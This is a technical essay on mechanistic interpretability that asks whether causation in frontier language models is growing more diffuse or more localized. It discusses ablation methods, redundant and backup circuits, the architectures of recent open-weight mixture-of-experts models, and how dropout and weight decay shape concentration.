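# Whether causation in frontier AI models will grow more diffuse or more localized

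## What it means for a behaviour to be diffuse or localized

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a very large number of separable components take part in each prediction. A behaviour is localized when few components contribute to it and at least one is individually necessary, meaning that switching it off destroys the behaviour. A behaviour is diffuse when many components contribute to it and few or none are individually necessary. Researchers sometimes trace an output to a handful of components, and sometimes to hundreds that each contribute a little, any one of which can be removed without losing the output.

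The distinction belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms by which a neural network produces its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), so researchers have to find the mechanisms after training. They hope to use them in circuit-level audits, safety inspections that look for the internal components behind a behaviour instead of testing outputs alone. Such an audit is much easier when the behaviour is localized. Frontier models, the most capable current models, differ in several ways from the small ones on which researchers developed most interpretability methods, and it is an open question whether these differences concentrate causation in fewer components or spread it across more.

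### Components and the residual stream

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention part is made of several attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and the MLP block is made of neurons, which each compute a single number. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual account, in which attention mostly moves information around and the MLP blocks enrich it with new concepts. Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP block with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A component is any of these parts that researchers can remove or alter separately: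 a head, an MLP block, a neuron or an expert.

It makes sense to speak of a component's contribution because of the way the outputs combine. In the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave, every layer reads from a shared running vector, the residual stream, and adds its result back in. The stream does no processing of its own. It is simply the original token vector plus the output of every earlier layer, and the heads within a layer add their outputs independently too. At the top of the stack the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary:

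logits = U × (token vector + sum of head outputs + sum of MLP outputs)

Because U is a fixed matrix, the score of any one word is a sum of terms, one per component. In practice this split is slightly inexact, because a normalization step just before U rescales the whole sum.

Researchers usually track the gap between two logits. A standard test prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) use the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" as the score and calculate how much each head and MLP block contributes to it. Some contributions are negative, because certain heads lower the logit of whichever name the model is about to give. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that reproduces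 most of the model's performance on a task like this.

Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the residual stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. Models can work within such limits through superposition, in which a layer represents more features (properties of the text) than it has dimensions, so that features share neurons.

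### How ablation and patching test for causes

Ablation means replacing a component's output and measuring how the model's output changes. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over ordinary text, and resampling with its value on an unrelated prompt.

Activation patching is more controlled. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with grammatical agreement. The prompt "The manager" calls for "is". The researcher first runs "The managers", which calls for "are", and records the activation of one component. Then the researcher runs "The manager" again with the recorded activation in place of the natural one. If "are" becomes more likely relative to "is", the component has a causal effect on the choice of verb, and the size of the shift is its indirect effect. The researcher can also start from the altered prompt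 and restore one component to its original value. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) explains that corrupting a healthy run ("noising") measures necessity, and repairing a corrupted one ("denoising") measures sufficiency.

An ablation's result depends on the choice of replacement value. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), mean ablation of two different sets of heads each lowered the benchmark score from about 60 to about 50, so the test barely distinguished the sets. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain this dependence by placing all ablations on one scale, where +1 is the component's natural signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the opposite signal. The positions of zero and mean ablation on that scale vary from prompt to prompt, and the experimenter normally doesn't know them.

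How an ablation is implemented can matter just as much. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a naive and a corrected way of zeroing heads on a copying task, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. With the corrected method, five heads stood out clearly against a control of a thousand random draws of other heads. So single-head ablation can support a causal claim, but a drop in score without controls is weak evidence.

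### A voting example

Suppose a model gives a certain answer only when the summed contributions of its components exceed 4. In one version, five components contribute 1.0 each, for a total of 5. Removing any one of them lowers the total to 4, and the answer fails. In another version, a hundred components contribute 0.05 each, which also totals 5. Removing nineteen of them still leaves 4.05, so the answer fails only when a twentieth is removed.

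Philosophers of causation discuss the same case using an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six winning voters could have reversed the result alone, but no single voter could have reversed an 11–0 win. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Each voter in the 11–0 election scores 1/6, because five others have to switch first. By the same formula, each of the five strong components scores 1 and each of the hundred weak ones scores 1/20.

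Interpretability studies mostly use three other measures. The simplest is the largest single-ablation effect, which is the biggest drop in score from removing any one component. Another is the number of removals needed for 80% damage. The researcher removes components, strongest first, until the score has fallen by 80% of the drop that removing every candidate would cause. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a cumulative test of this sort. The probability of the correct answer fell rapidly to zero as the top-ranked heads were removed. When low-ranked heads from the same layers were removed instead, it fell to zero only after almost all of the heads were gone.

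The effective number of components is (Σc)²/Σc², where c is the contribution of each component. For the five strong components this is 25/5 = 5, and for the hundred weak ones it is 25/0.25 = 100. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament without letting tiny ones inflate the figure. Neuroscientists call it the participation ratio. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) explains that it ranges from 1, when a single component contributes everything, to the total number of components, when all contribute equally. Negative contributions distort the result because they cancel positive ones in the numerator but still add to the denominator. For example, components of +3 and −2 give an effective number of 0.08. Anyone applying the formula to a model therefore has to decide how to treat components that work against the answer.

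| | Five of 1.0 | A hundred of 0.05 | One of 3.0 and forty of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single-ablation effect | 1.0 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| Removals until the answer fails | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Removals for 80% damage to the score | 4 | 80 | 21 |
| Effective number of components | 5 | 100 | 2.7 |

Real models often resemble the last column more than the simpler cases in the other columns. In that column, one component is necessary and the effective number is under 3, yet it takes 21 removals to reduce the score by 80%. The arithmetic also assumes that removing one component leaves the contributions of the others unchanged. This assumption regularly fails because of self-repair, the measured tendency of remaining components to restore part of what an ablation removed.

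### Four questions in one word

"Diffuse" can refer to several properties that don't always occur together. Two of them are how many components contribute, which the effective number measures, and whether any component is necessary. In the voting model, a component is necessary when its contribution is at least as large as the margin by which the total exceeds the threshold. That margin is 1.0 in both versions, so a component contributing 1.0 is necessary and one contributing 0.05 is not. If two components instead contribute 4.5 each, the effective number is 2, which is very concentrated, but removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, since the other is enough on its own. This behaviour is neither localized nor diffuse as defined above.

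A behaviour may also have more than one sufficient circuit. With five components contributing 1.0 each, only the full set exceeds 4. With a hundred contributing 0.05 each, any 81 will do, which allows more than 10²⁰ different sufficient sets. Any two of these sets share at least 62 members, and removing one set leaves only 19 components, too few to produce the answer. The pair at 4.5 each has just two minimal sufficient circuits, with no components in common. Such disjoint alternatives are more worrying, because an auditor can find and remove one circuit without changing the answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative sufficient sets occur in trained language models and are common when the model is unsure of its answer.

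A behaviour can be localized in a component that also serves many other behaviours. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that attention heads are polysemantic as well. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) applies the effective-number formula in reverse, to count the tokens that a single unit responds to, and finds a median of 115. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure how specific a circuit is to its task by taking the damage that removing the circuit does to that task and subtracting the average damage to other tasks. The five heads that stood out in the copying experiment were not robustly specific to copying.

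All four answers depend on the choice of unit. If the hundred weak contributors are neurons in the same MLP block, the behaviour is diffuse across neurons but localized to one block. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, heads or layers, so no choice of unit is privileged. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating a single unit that distinguished function words from content words changed predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a negligible amount. Many units carried that feature, so the paper recommends ablating the feature's direction in the vector space, which removes it from all of them at once.

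A behaviour doesn't always look more diffuse when measured in finer units. Ahmad and colleagues had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. They found that one neuron in one model, and two in each of the others, accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. A claim that a model is becoming more diffuse means little without a specified unit, which in mixture-of-experts models could also be the expert.

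### Mueller's argument about redundant causes

The tests above rest on a counterfactual idea of cause, in which C caused E if E would not have occurred without C. The idea goes back to David Hume, and the philosopher David Lewis formalized it in 1973. Mueller argues that interpretability researchers adopted this idea along with its known defects, and that the defects bias their findings in a predictable direction.

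The main defect of the counterfactual test is that it misses redundant causes. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so by the counterfactual test neither throw is a cause. This is called overdetermination, where several causes are active at once and the effect would still occur if any one of them were removed. In Mueller's neural version, two neurons feed a third whose response levels off. Either input alone drives the third neuron nearly to its ceiling, so removing one makes almost no difference, and testing components one at a time would miss both.

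In the related case of preemption, or backup, a second cause does little until the first is gone. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later if hers had missed. The known example in language models is in GPT-2, a small, early OpenAI model, where "backup" heads for the Mary-and-John task become active once researchers ablate the primary ones. Mueller expects that ablating one component at a time will find the primary component and miss the backup.

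When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the two groups of heads separately in GPT-2, the backups scored 0.74 and the primaries only 0.14. The order reversed when they held downstream components at their original values to prevent them from compensating, with the primaries scoring 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Ahmad and colleagues dispute that the backups are a reserve that switches on at all. They argue that most of the apparent backups already push against the primary signal in the intact model, and that ablation merely lifts that opposition. If they are right, much of what looks like preemption involves no second, independently sufficient cause.

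Mueller acknowledges a limit to this argument. In neural networks, several causes of one effect are often additive, so each has a measurable effect, and as of 2024 nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. For example, removing one of the hundred weak voters leaves the answer unchanged but lowers the sum by 0.05, which a sensitive enough measurement would detect. But Mueller also points out that circuit searches usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.1, a search would find all five strong components and none of the hundred weak ones, although both groups add the same total to the sum.

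Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) later found evidence of stronger redundancy. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, they sorted the connections in GPT-2's circuits into three types by their logic. An AND gate needs every input, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs. The paper proves that noising alone cannot recover a complete OR gate and that denoising alone cannot recover a complete AND gate. As expected, removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect on the model's output. The inputs to OR gates almost always came from heads with the same function. However, the method can misclassify ADDER connections as OR connections when the noising and denoising searches return circuits of different sizes.

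*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports that, at one point in training, ablating eight first-layer heads together lowered the task score by 2.80, while the effects of ablating each head separately summed to 0.078. By the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the separate effects summed to 1.33, so the heads had gone from almost fully redundant to almost additive. These figures don't show whether the early redundancy was overdetermination or backup, but in either case, testing heads one at a time would have missed nearly all of the group's contribution at that point.

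Mueller's other complaint is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. A hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and survives because they ducked, but it would be odd to say they survived because of the boulder. Similarly, a component can affect an intermediate step without measurably changing the output, and a search that measures only effects on the output will miss it. Mueller re-examined a circuit for continuing numbered lists in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, in which the key feature had seemed to have no earlier causes. Tracing the causes of that feature, instead of the causes of the output, revealed earlier features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

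Testing every combination of components would solve the redundancy problem, but the smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 heads and so 2¹⁴⁴ combinations. Mueller suggests greedy searches over sets, more varied prompts, and injecting activity into inactive components as well as removing it from active ones. Backups are easier to find, since a researcher can ablate the known components first and see what changes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this, and in eleven of twelve test settings its scores correlated with the repair each head performed. Overdetermination offers no such starting point, because testing components one at a time doesn't reveal any member of the group.

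Mueller argues against accepting a few missed components as a general policy, even when the search space is very large, because models may store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others. Searches would then repeatedly miss components behind the same kinds of behaviour, and an auditor could not tell which kinds those were.

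## How frontier models are built now

How redundantly a model stores a behaviour depends partly on how its developers design and train it, and six trends could affect this redundancy. Developers have largely stopped using dropout, which randomly zeroes units during training so that the model cannot rely on any one of them. They reportedly train for a single epoch (one full pass through the data) and make each generation of models wider. They also route tokens to sparse experts, use distillation (training a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs) and apply quantization (storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits). Some of these descriptions fit current models better than others.

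Most of the public detail concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers a large model, V4-Pro, and a smaller one, V4-Flash. The table also draws on the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, Zhipu AI's *GLM-5* (2026), Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model. Two outside studies, *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) and *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), list the architecture of two of Alibaba's Qwen models. A third, *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), lists that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

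| Model | Date | Dropout | Passes over the data (tokens seen, trillions) | Residual width | Layers | Experts per layer, total / active | Attention | Training and serving precision | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | not stated | not stated (33) | 7,168 in each of 4 streams | 61 | 384 + 1 / 6 + 1 | compressed, partly sparse | 8-bit; expert weights 4-bit from post-training on | over 10 teachers |
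| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | June 2026 | not stated | not stated (32) | 4,096 in each of 4 streams | 43 | 256 + 1 / 6 + 1 | compressed, partly sparse | as V4-Pro | as V4-Pro |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | – | – | 7,168 | 93 | 896 + 2 / 16 + 2 | 69 linear layers, 24 full | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations from fine-tuning on | 9 teachers |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | – | – | 7,168 | 61 | 256 + 1 / 8 + 1 | – | – | – |
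| GLM-5 | February 2026 | – | – (28.5) | 6,144 | 80 | 256 / – | sparse | – | between training stages |
| ERNIE 5.0 | February 2026 | samples sub-models | – | – | – | under 3% active | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | early 2026 | – | – | 2,048 | 40 | 256 + 1 / 8 + 1 | 30 linear layers, 10 full | – | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | – | – (36) | – | 48 | 128 / 8 | full | – | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2025 | – | – | – | – | 32 / 4 | – | – | – |

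"Not stated" means that the developer's report omits the item. A dash means that the value is unconfirmed; the developer may or may not have published it. The number after a plus sign is the number of shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing.

### Dropout and single-pass training

Dropout rates fell for a decade before dropout disappeared from developers' reports. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) gives a rate of 0.5 when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced the method in 2012, 0.3 in the original transformer of 2017, and 0.1 in the later language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5. The 2023 report on Meta's LLaMA doesn't mention dropout. Neither does DeepSeek's 2026 report on V4, though it gives the optimizer, the learning rates and a weight decay of 0.1. The omission doesn't prove that the rate was zero, but a developer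 who lists settings in that much detail would probably have listed dropout too.

The usual explanation is that dropout protects against overfitting, and a model that sees each text only once has little opportunity to overfit. Liu and colleagues found that small models did better without dropout in single-epoch pretraining, but they switched it back on for fine-tuning because the models then saw the same examples more than once. They also suspect that dropout makes a network store several copies of a fact, which is why training without it might affect localization.

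ERNIE 5.0 is a partial exception. During pretraining, Baidu repeatedly samples a sub-model with fewer layers, less width or fewer active experts, and updates it together with the full model. The sub-model has to predict the text without the missing parts, so this "elastic training" resembles dropout applied to whole blocks of the network. Baidu reports near-full performance from a version with 35.8% of the total parameters and 53.7% of the active parameters. This result is expected if elastic training builds in redundancy, but benchmark scores can't show whether any particular behaviour has a backup mechanism.

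It is harder to establish whether pretraining still makes a single pass over the data. Chai and Xiong (*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, 2026) write that pretraining increasingly repeats data, because training sets have to grow with model size and the stock of public human-written text grows more slowly. Developers have little reason to avoid a second pass, because in the paper's main experiments a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one.

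There is little direct evidence of how often particular models train on the same document. DeepSeek describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens and trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, which is consistent with roughly one pass over the corpus as assembled. But a developer can include a valuable document several times, so one pass over the corpus may be several passes over that document. Zhipu samples code for GLM-5 according to quality, which may mean the model trains on better files more often. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens include synthetic text, and where that text paraphrases existing documents, the model trains on the same content again even if no document is repeated.

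So "single-pass" probably still describes training on most of the data fairly well, but not on the parts developers value most. If repetition keeps growing, overfitting could return, and with it the original reason for using dropout. Chai and Xiong note that Baidu already uses a related technique, BPE-dropout, to reduce overfitting to frequent patterns. BPE-dropout randomly changes how words split into tokens. Unlike ordinary dropout, it leaves every unit in the network switched on, so it doesn't directly favor keeping spare components.

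### Width has stalled while experts multiply

Among the largest open models, residual width doesn't grow steadily with size. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, but all three have a residual width of 7,168. The number of routed experts per layer does increase, from 256 to 384 to 896. A.X K2's developers say the main change in scale from A.X K1 was an increase from 192 to 256 routed experts, while the parameters active on each token stayed at 33 billion.

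Zhipu increased its model's width by 20%, from 5,120 in GLM-4.5 to 6,144 in GLM-5, but it increased the number of experts by 60%, from 160 to 256, and doubled the total parameters. The later GLM-5.3 has the same 744 billion parameters as GLM-5, according to *XM-Sparse* (2026), a study of how to serve such models efficiently.

The number of parameters active on each token has also grown, not just the number of experts that are inactive on most tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Kimi K3 activates 104 billion and has 93 layers, compared with 61 in A.X K2 and V4-Pro. More components therefore take part in each prediction, even though the residual stream they share is no wider.

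The share of experts active on each token has fallen. It is 4 of 32 (12.5%) in gpt-oss-20b and 8 of 128 (6.3%) in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The slightly larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B uses 8 of 256 (3.1%), so Alibaba doubled the number of experts at nearly the same model size. Among the largest models, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B uses 10 of 512 (2.0%), according to *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026). Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 (1.8%), and V4-Pro uses 6 of 384 (1.6%). In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) call this decline an industry trend and expect it to make individual components easier to interpret.

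Adding experts while keeping the width fixed gives V4-Pro far more neurons than dimensions. Each expert has 3,072 neurons, so the 385 experts in a layer have about 1.18 million, or 165 for every dimension of the width. Only seven experts run on each token, and their 21,504 neurons amount to 3 per dimension. Across all 61 layers, the model has 23,424 routed experts and uses 366 of them on a token. Kimi K3 has 82,432 and uses 1,472. An auditor has far more components to consider than in GPT-2, but can see immediately from the router's record that most of them did not run on a given token.

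In the first three layers of both V4 models, a fixed function of the token's identity assigns the experts, so the same token always goes to the same experts and there is no learned routing to explain.

### Changes to the residual stream and attention

The two largest open-weight models in the table, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have also changed the residual stream, which in a standard transformer is a plain running sum. V4-Pro keeps four parallel streams of 7,168 numbers each, 28,672 in total, and updates them at each layer by this rule:

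new streams = B × streams + C × layer(A × streams)

Here A blends the four streams into one input vector of 7,168 numbers, C spreads the layer's output back over the four, and B mixes the streams. The entries of B are never negative, and each of its rows and columns sums to 1, which keeps the signal from growing as it passes through many layers. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that the extra streams do not change the layers' inner design. The model can therefore carry more information between layers, while each layer still works at the old width. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026), a study of V4-Flash, describes the mixing as near-identity, meaning each stream passes mostly unmixed from layer to layer.

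Kimi K3 uses a different mechanism, Attention Residuals. According to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model retrieves earlier representations selectively, whereas a standard transformer accumulates them uniformly. Its 93 layers form eight blocks. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that each layer weighs at most nine sources: the original token vector, summaries of the finished blocks and the running total of the current block.

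Both designs make a component's contribution harder to measure. Each head or MLP block still adds a term to the final sum, but the model now weights that term and computes the weight afresh for each token. Ablating a component removes its term and can also change the weights on the others, so part of the measured effect may come from those changed weights.

Attention has changed just as much. Researchers worked out the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2, where every head can attend to every earlier token. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers work like that. The other 69 use linear attention, which keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it with each token. Qwen3.5 has the same ratio of three linear layers to one full layer. In GLM-5.3, each new token attends to only 2,048 selected earlier tokens. DeepSeek-V4 alternates between two kinds of layer. One kind merges every 4 tokens into one entry and attends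 to only the most relevant entries. The other merges every 128 tokens and attends to all the resulting entries. Circuits that copy a specific earlier word might therefore concentrate in the few layers with precise access to it, although nobody has yet shown this for these models.

### Low precision and distillation as parts of training

Quantization was once mainly something users did to a finished model, but DeepSeek and Moonshot now build it into training. During V4's post-training, DeepSeek rounds the expert weights to 4 bits on every forward pass while the optimizer keeps a full-precision copy, so the model learns to work with the rounded values. The deployed model runs on the 4-bit weights. Moonshot does the same for Kimi K3 from the first stage of fine-tuning onward. The configuration file, as SemiAnalysis lists it, exempts the attention layers, the shared experts and the one dense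 MLP block, so the 4-bit format applies mainly to the routed experts. Because quantization happened during the last stages of training, these models have no finished high-precision original to compare with a compressed copy.

The word "distillation" suggests a large teacher and a small student, and for these models that picture is misleading. DeepSeek starts from one base model and trains separate specialists from it in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. It then merges more than ten of them into a single model. The student writes its own answers, and training pushes its probabilities for each next token toward those of the relevant specialist. Formally, it minimizes a weighted sum of divergences:

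loss = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ teacher i)

where KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from those of teacher i, and wᵢ is the weight on that teacher. Moonshot trained nine teachers for Kimi K3, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort, according to the commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Zhipu distils between successive stages of GLM-5's training so that the model doesn't forget what it learned earlier.

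Unlike distillation into a smaller student, none of this forces the model into fewer components. The merged model could even end up with more if it keeps separate mechanisms from different specialists. Evidence from small distilled students may therefore have little bearing on these models.

### How far open models can stand in for closed ones

The open models are close to the best closed models in capability. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by about three to six months. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that in July 2026 Kimi K3 scored 57 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI concedes that K3 trails both models overall and in user experience. The gap is wider in expert science. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics,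 K3 scored 23.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the November report on another open family, also names expert-level scientific reasoning as that family's main remaining gap.

Similar scores are weak evidence of similar internals. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out within about two months of each other, but they differ in attention mechanism, residual connections and number of experts.

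Sparse experts are the feature closed models are most likely to share, because they save computation for any developer. The open-weight models gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI and Gemma 4 26B from Google both use a mixture of experts, so both companies at least know the design well. The width and precision of closed models are much less certain. Chinese developers have limited computing power, and some of their design choices reflect this. For example, Zhipu reduced GLM-5's layer count to cut communication between chips. A company with more hardware might prefer a wider or less sparse model.

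Outside guesses are a poor substitute for disclosure. Before Moonshot published the number of active parameters in Kimi K3, *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated it at 50 billion, less than half the true figure of 104 billion.

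## What theory predicts for each trend

One way to judge these trends is to work out what each does in networks simple enough to solve on paper. Dropout is the easiest case because its effect in linear regression has an exact formula.

### Why dropout spreads causes

In a linear model, each feature contributes its value x times its weight w, and the output is the sum. During training, dropout sets each feature to zero with probability δ and divides the rest by 1 − δ, which keeps the average output the same. But the output now varies at random, and under a squared-error loss that variance adds to the expected loss. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived the penalty for a broad class of models. For linear regression it comes to this:

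expected loss = ordinary loss + δ/(1 − δ) × Σw²x²

Suppose that n features are identical, each with value 1, and that the model fits the data whenever their weights sum to 1. Without dropout, every split of the weight fits equally well, because the ordinary loss depends only on the sum. Dropout adds a penalty that grows with Σw². Write each weight as 1/n plus a deviation d. The deviations sum to zero, so Σw² = 1/n + Σd², which is lowest when every weight is 1/n.

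At δ = 0.5, for example, a single feature with weight 1 gives an output of either 0 or 2, and the variance is 1. Two features with weight 0.5 each give an output of 0, 1 or 2, and the variance falls to 0.5.

The effective number of components, (Σc)²/Σc², equals 1/Σw² here. The dropout penalty is therefore δ/(1 − δ) divided by the effective number, so in this model spreading directly lowers the penalty. Liu and colleagues make no theoretical claims about dropout, but they suggest this penalty as a starting point for later work.

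Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, proved a similar result for linear networks with one hidden layer. The penalty is proportional to Σ‖u‖²‖v‖², where v and u are a hidden node's incoming and outgoing weights, and at the optimum every node has the same influence. Nodes often have to mix directions to achieve this. If a task has one strong direction and one weak one, giving each its own node would leave the nodes unequal, so the best network puts some of both in each node. Dropout can therefore make nodes shared as well as redundant.

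The result is more complicated in nonlinear models. For logistic regression, Wager and colleagues find that the penalty on each example also has a factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is small when the model is confident, and a feature adds no penalty on examples where it is absent. A rare feature that supports confident predictions therefore receives almost no penalty, so a behaviour with a rare trigger might stay in one component even under dropout.

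*Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) reports that the dropout penalty can even be negative in deep networks, and that units can come to rely on one another, which dropout was supposed to prevent. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, give some support to the simple picture. In their experiments, dropout made the input weights of hidden neurons cluster around a few orientations, forming groups of near-copies.

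### Why removing dropout may not localize anything

Developers who stop using dropout usually keep weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In its textbook form, weight decay adds a penalty proportional to Σw². For n identical features, this penalty has the same form as the dropout penalty and the same minimum, where each feature has a weight of 1/n.

The equal split arises even without weight decay. Identical features have identical gradients, so if gradient descent starts with every weight at zero, the weights stay equal and each reaches 1/n. If two weights instead start at 0.3 and 0, they receive equal updates and end at 0.65 and 0.35. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) and *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) show more generally that gradient descent from zero, with a small enough step, reaches the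 solution with the lowest Σw² among those that fit the data.

These results assume only one trained layer. With two, a component's contribution c is the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight. The weight-decay penalty, half the sum of their squares, is smallest when both weights are √c, and it then equals c. The total penalty for all the copies is Σc, which is 1 however the total contribution is divided among them. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (Parhi and Nowak, 2023) shows that weight decay in such networks acts as a penalty on absolute size instead of squared size, and so leaves many neurons with weights of exactly zero.

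With k trained layers in series, the penalty on a contribution of size c is proportional to c^(2/k). Splitting a contribution equally among n copies of a component therefore makes the total penalty n^(1 − 2/k) times what it would be if a single component made the whole contribution.

| Trained layers in series | Cost of one component | Cost of ten equal copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
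| 3 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.2 |

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves a general version for circuits that give identical outputs on the training data. Below two layers, every circuit keeps some weight at the optimum, and more efficient circuits get more. Above two layers, the paper describes a "rich get richer" effect in which the most efficient circuit ends up with all the weight. In *Representation Costs in Data Science*, Ongie and Parhi (2026) found a related property of ReLU networks, in which neurons output zero for negative inputs. With more than two layers, averaging two functions that have the same weight-decay penalty can produce a function with a higher penalty than either.

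Transformers meet these conditions only roughly, since attention and normalization break the simple scaling. By this reasoning, though, weight decay would put about the same total penalty on one neuron as on several copies of it, because a neuron has one layer of incoming weights and one of outgoing weights. It would penalize duplicate circuits more than a single circuit when each runs through several blocks.

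Real alternatives are rarely identical, and when they differ, even two layers can be enough to concentrate the output in the better one. Suppose one component gives 1.0 units of output per unit of weight and another gives 0.9. A squared penalty is lowest when the better component supplies 55% of the output, but an absolute-size penalty is lowest when it supplies all of it. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) describes the equivalence between a simple two-layer network with weight decay and LASSO, a standard statistical method that uses an absolute-size penalty to select a few variables out of many.

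The size of the starting weights also affects how spread out the solution is. A two-layer network can't start at exactly zero, because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights, so the weights would never change. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solved a simple network of this type for every scale of starting weights, without weight decay. Large starting weights led to the spread solution and tiny ones to the sparse solution. With two layers, the starting weights may have to be exponentially small to give the sparse solution, but with three they don't have to be nearly as small. In their experiments, standard starting weights put deep networks close to the boundary between the two regimes.

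Language models train on a cross-entropy loss. For losses of that kind, *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) reports that training eventually converges to the sparse solution from any finite starting scale. But a single pass over the data may end long before that limit applies.

The choice of optimizer also complicates the prediction. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that AdamW, a very common optimizer, doesn't minimize a squared penalty. If it converges when training on the full dataset at every step, the size of each weight is capped at 1 divided by the weight decay. A weight decay of 0.1 gives a cap of 10, so positive weights that sum to 1 stay under it however the total is divided among them. Another optimizer, Muon, flattens the singular values of each update so that no single direction in the vector space dominates, according to *OLion* (2026).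 This doesn't determine how many neurons carry a given direction.

Removing dropout therefore takes away one pressure towards spreading without adding any pressure towards concentration. Depth already had a concentrating effect when developers used dropout.

### The capacity argument

A different argument does predict less redundancy in current models. A model trained once on more data than it can absorb has no room for spare copies, because the weights storing a second copy of a fact could store a different fact instead.

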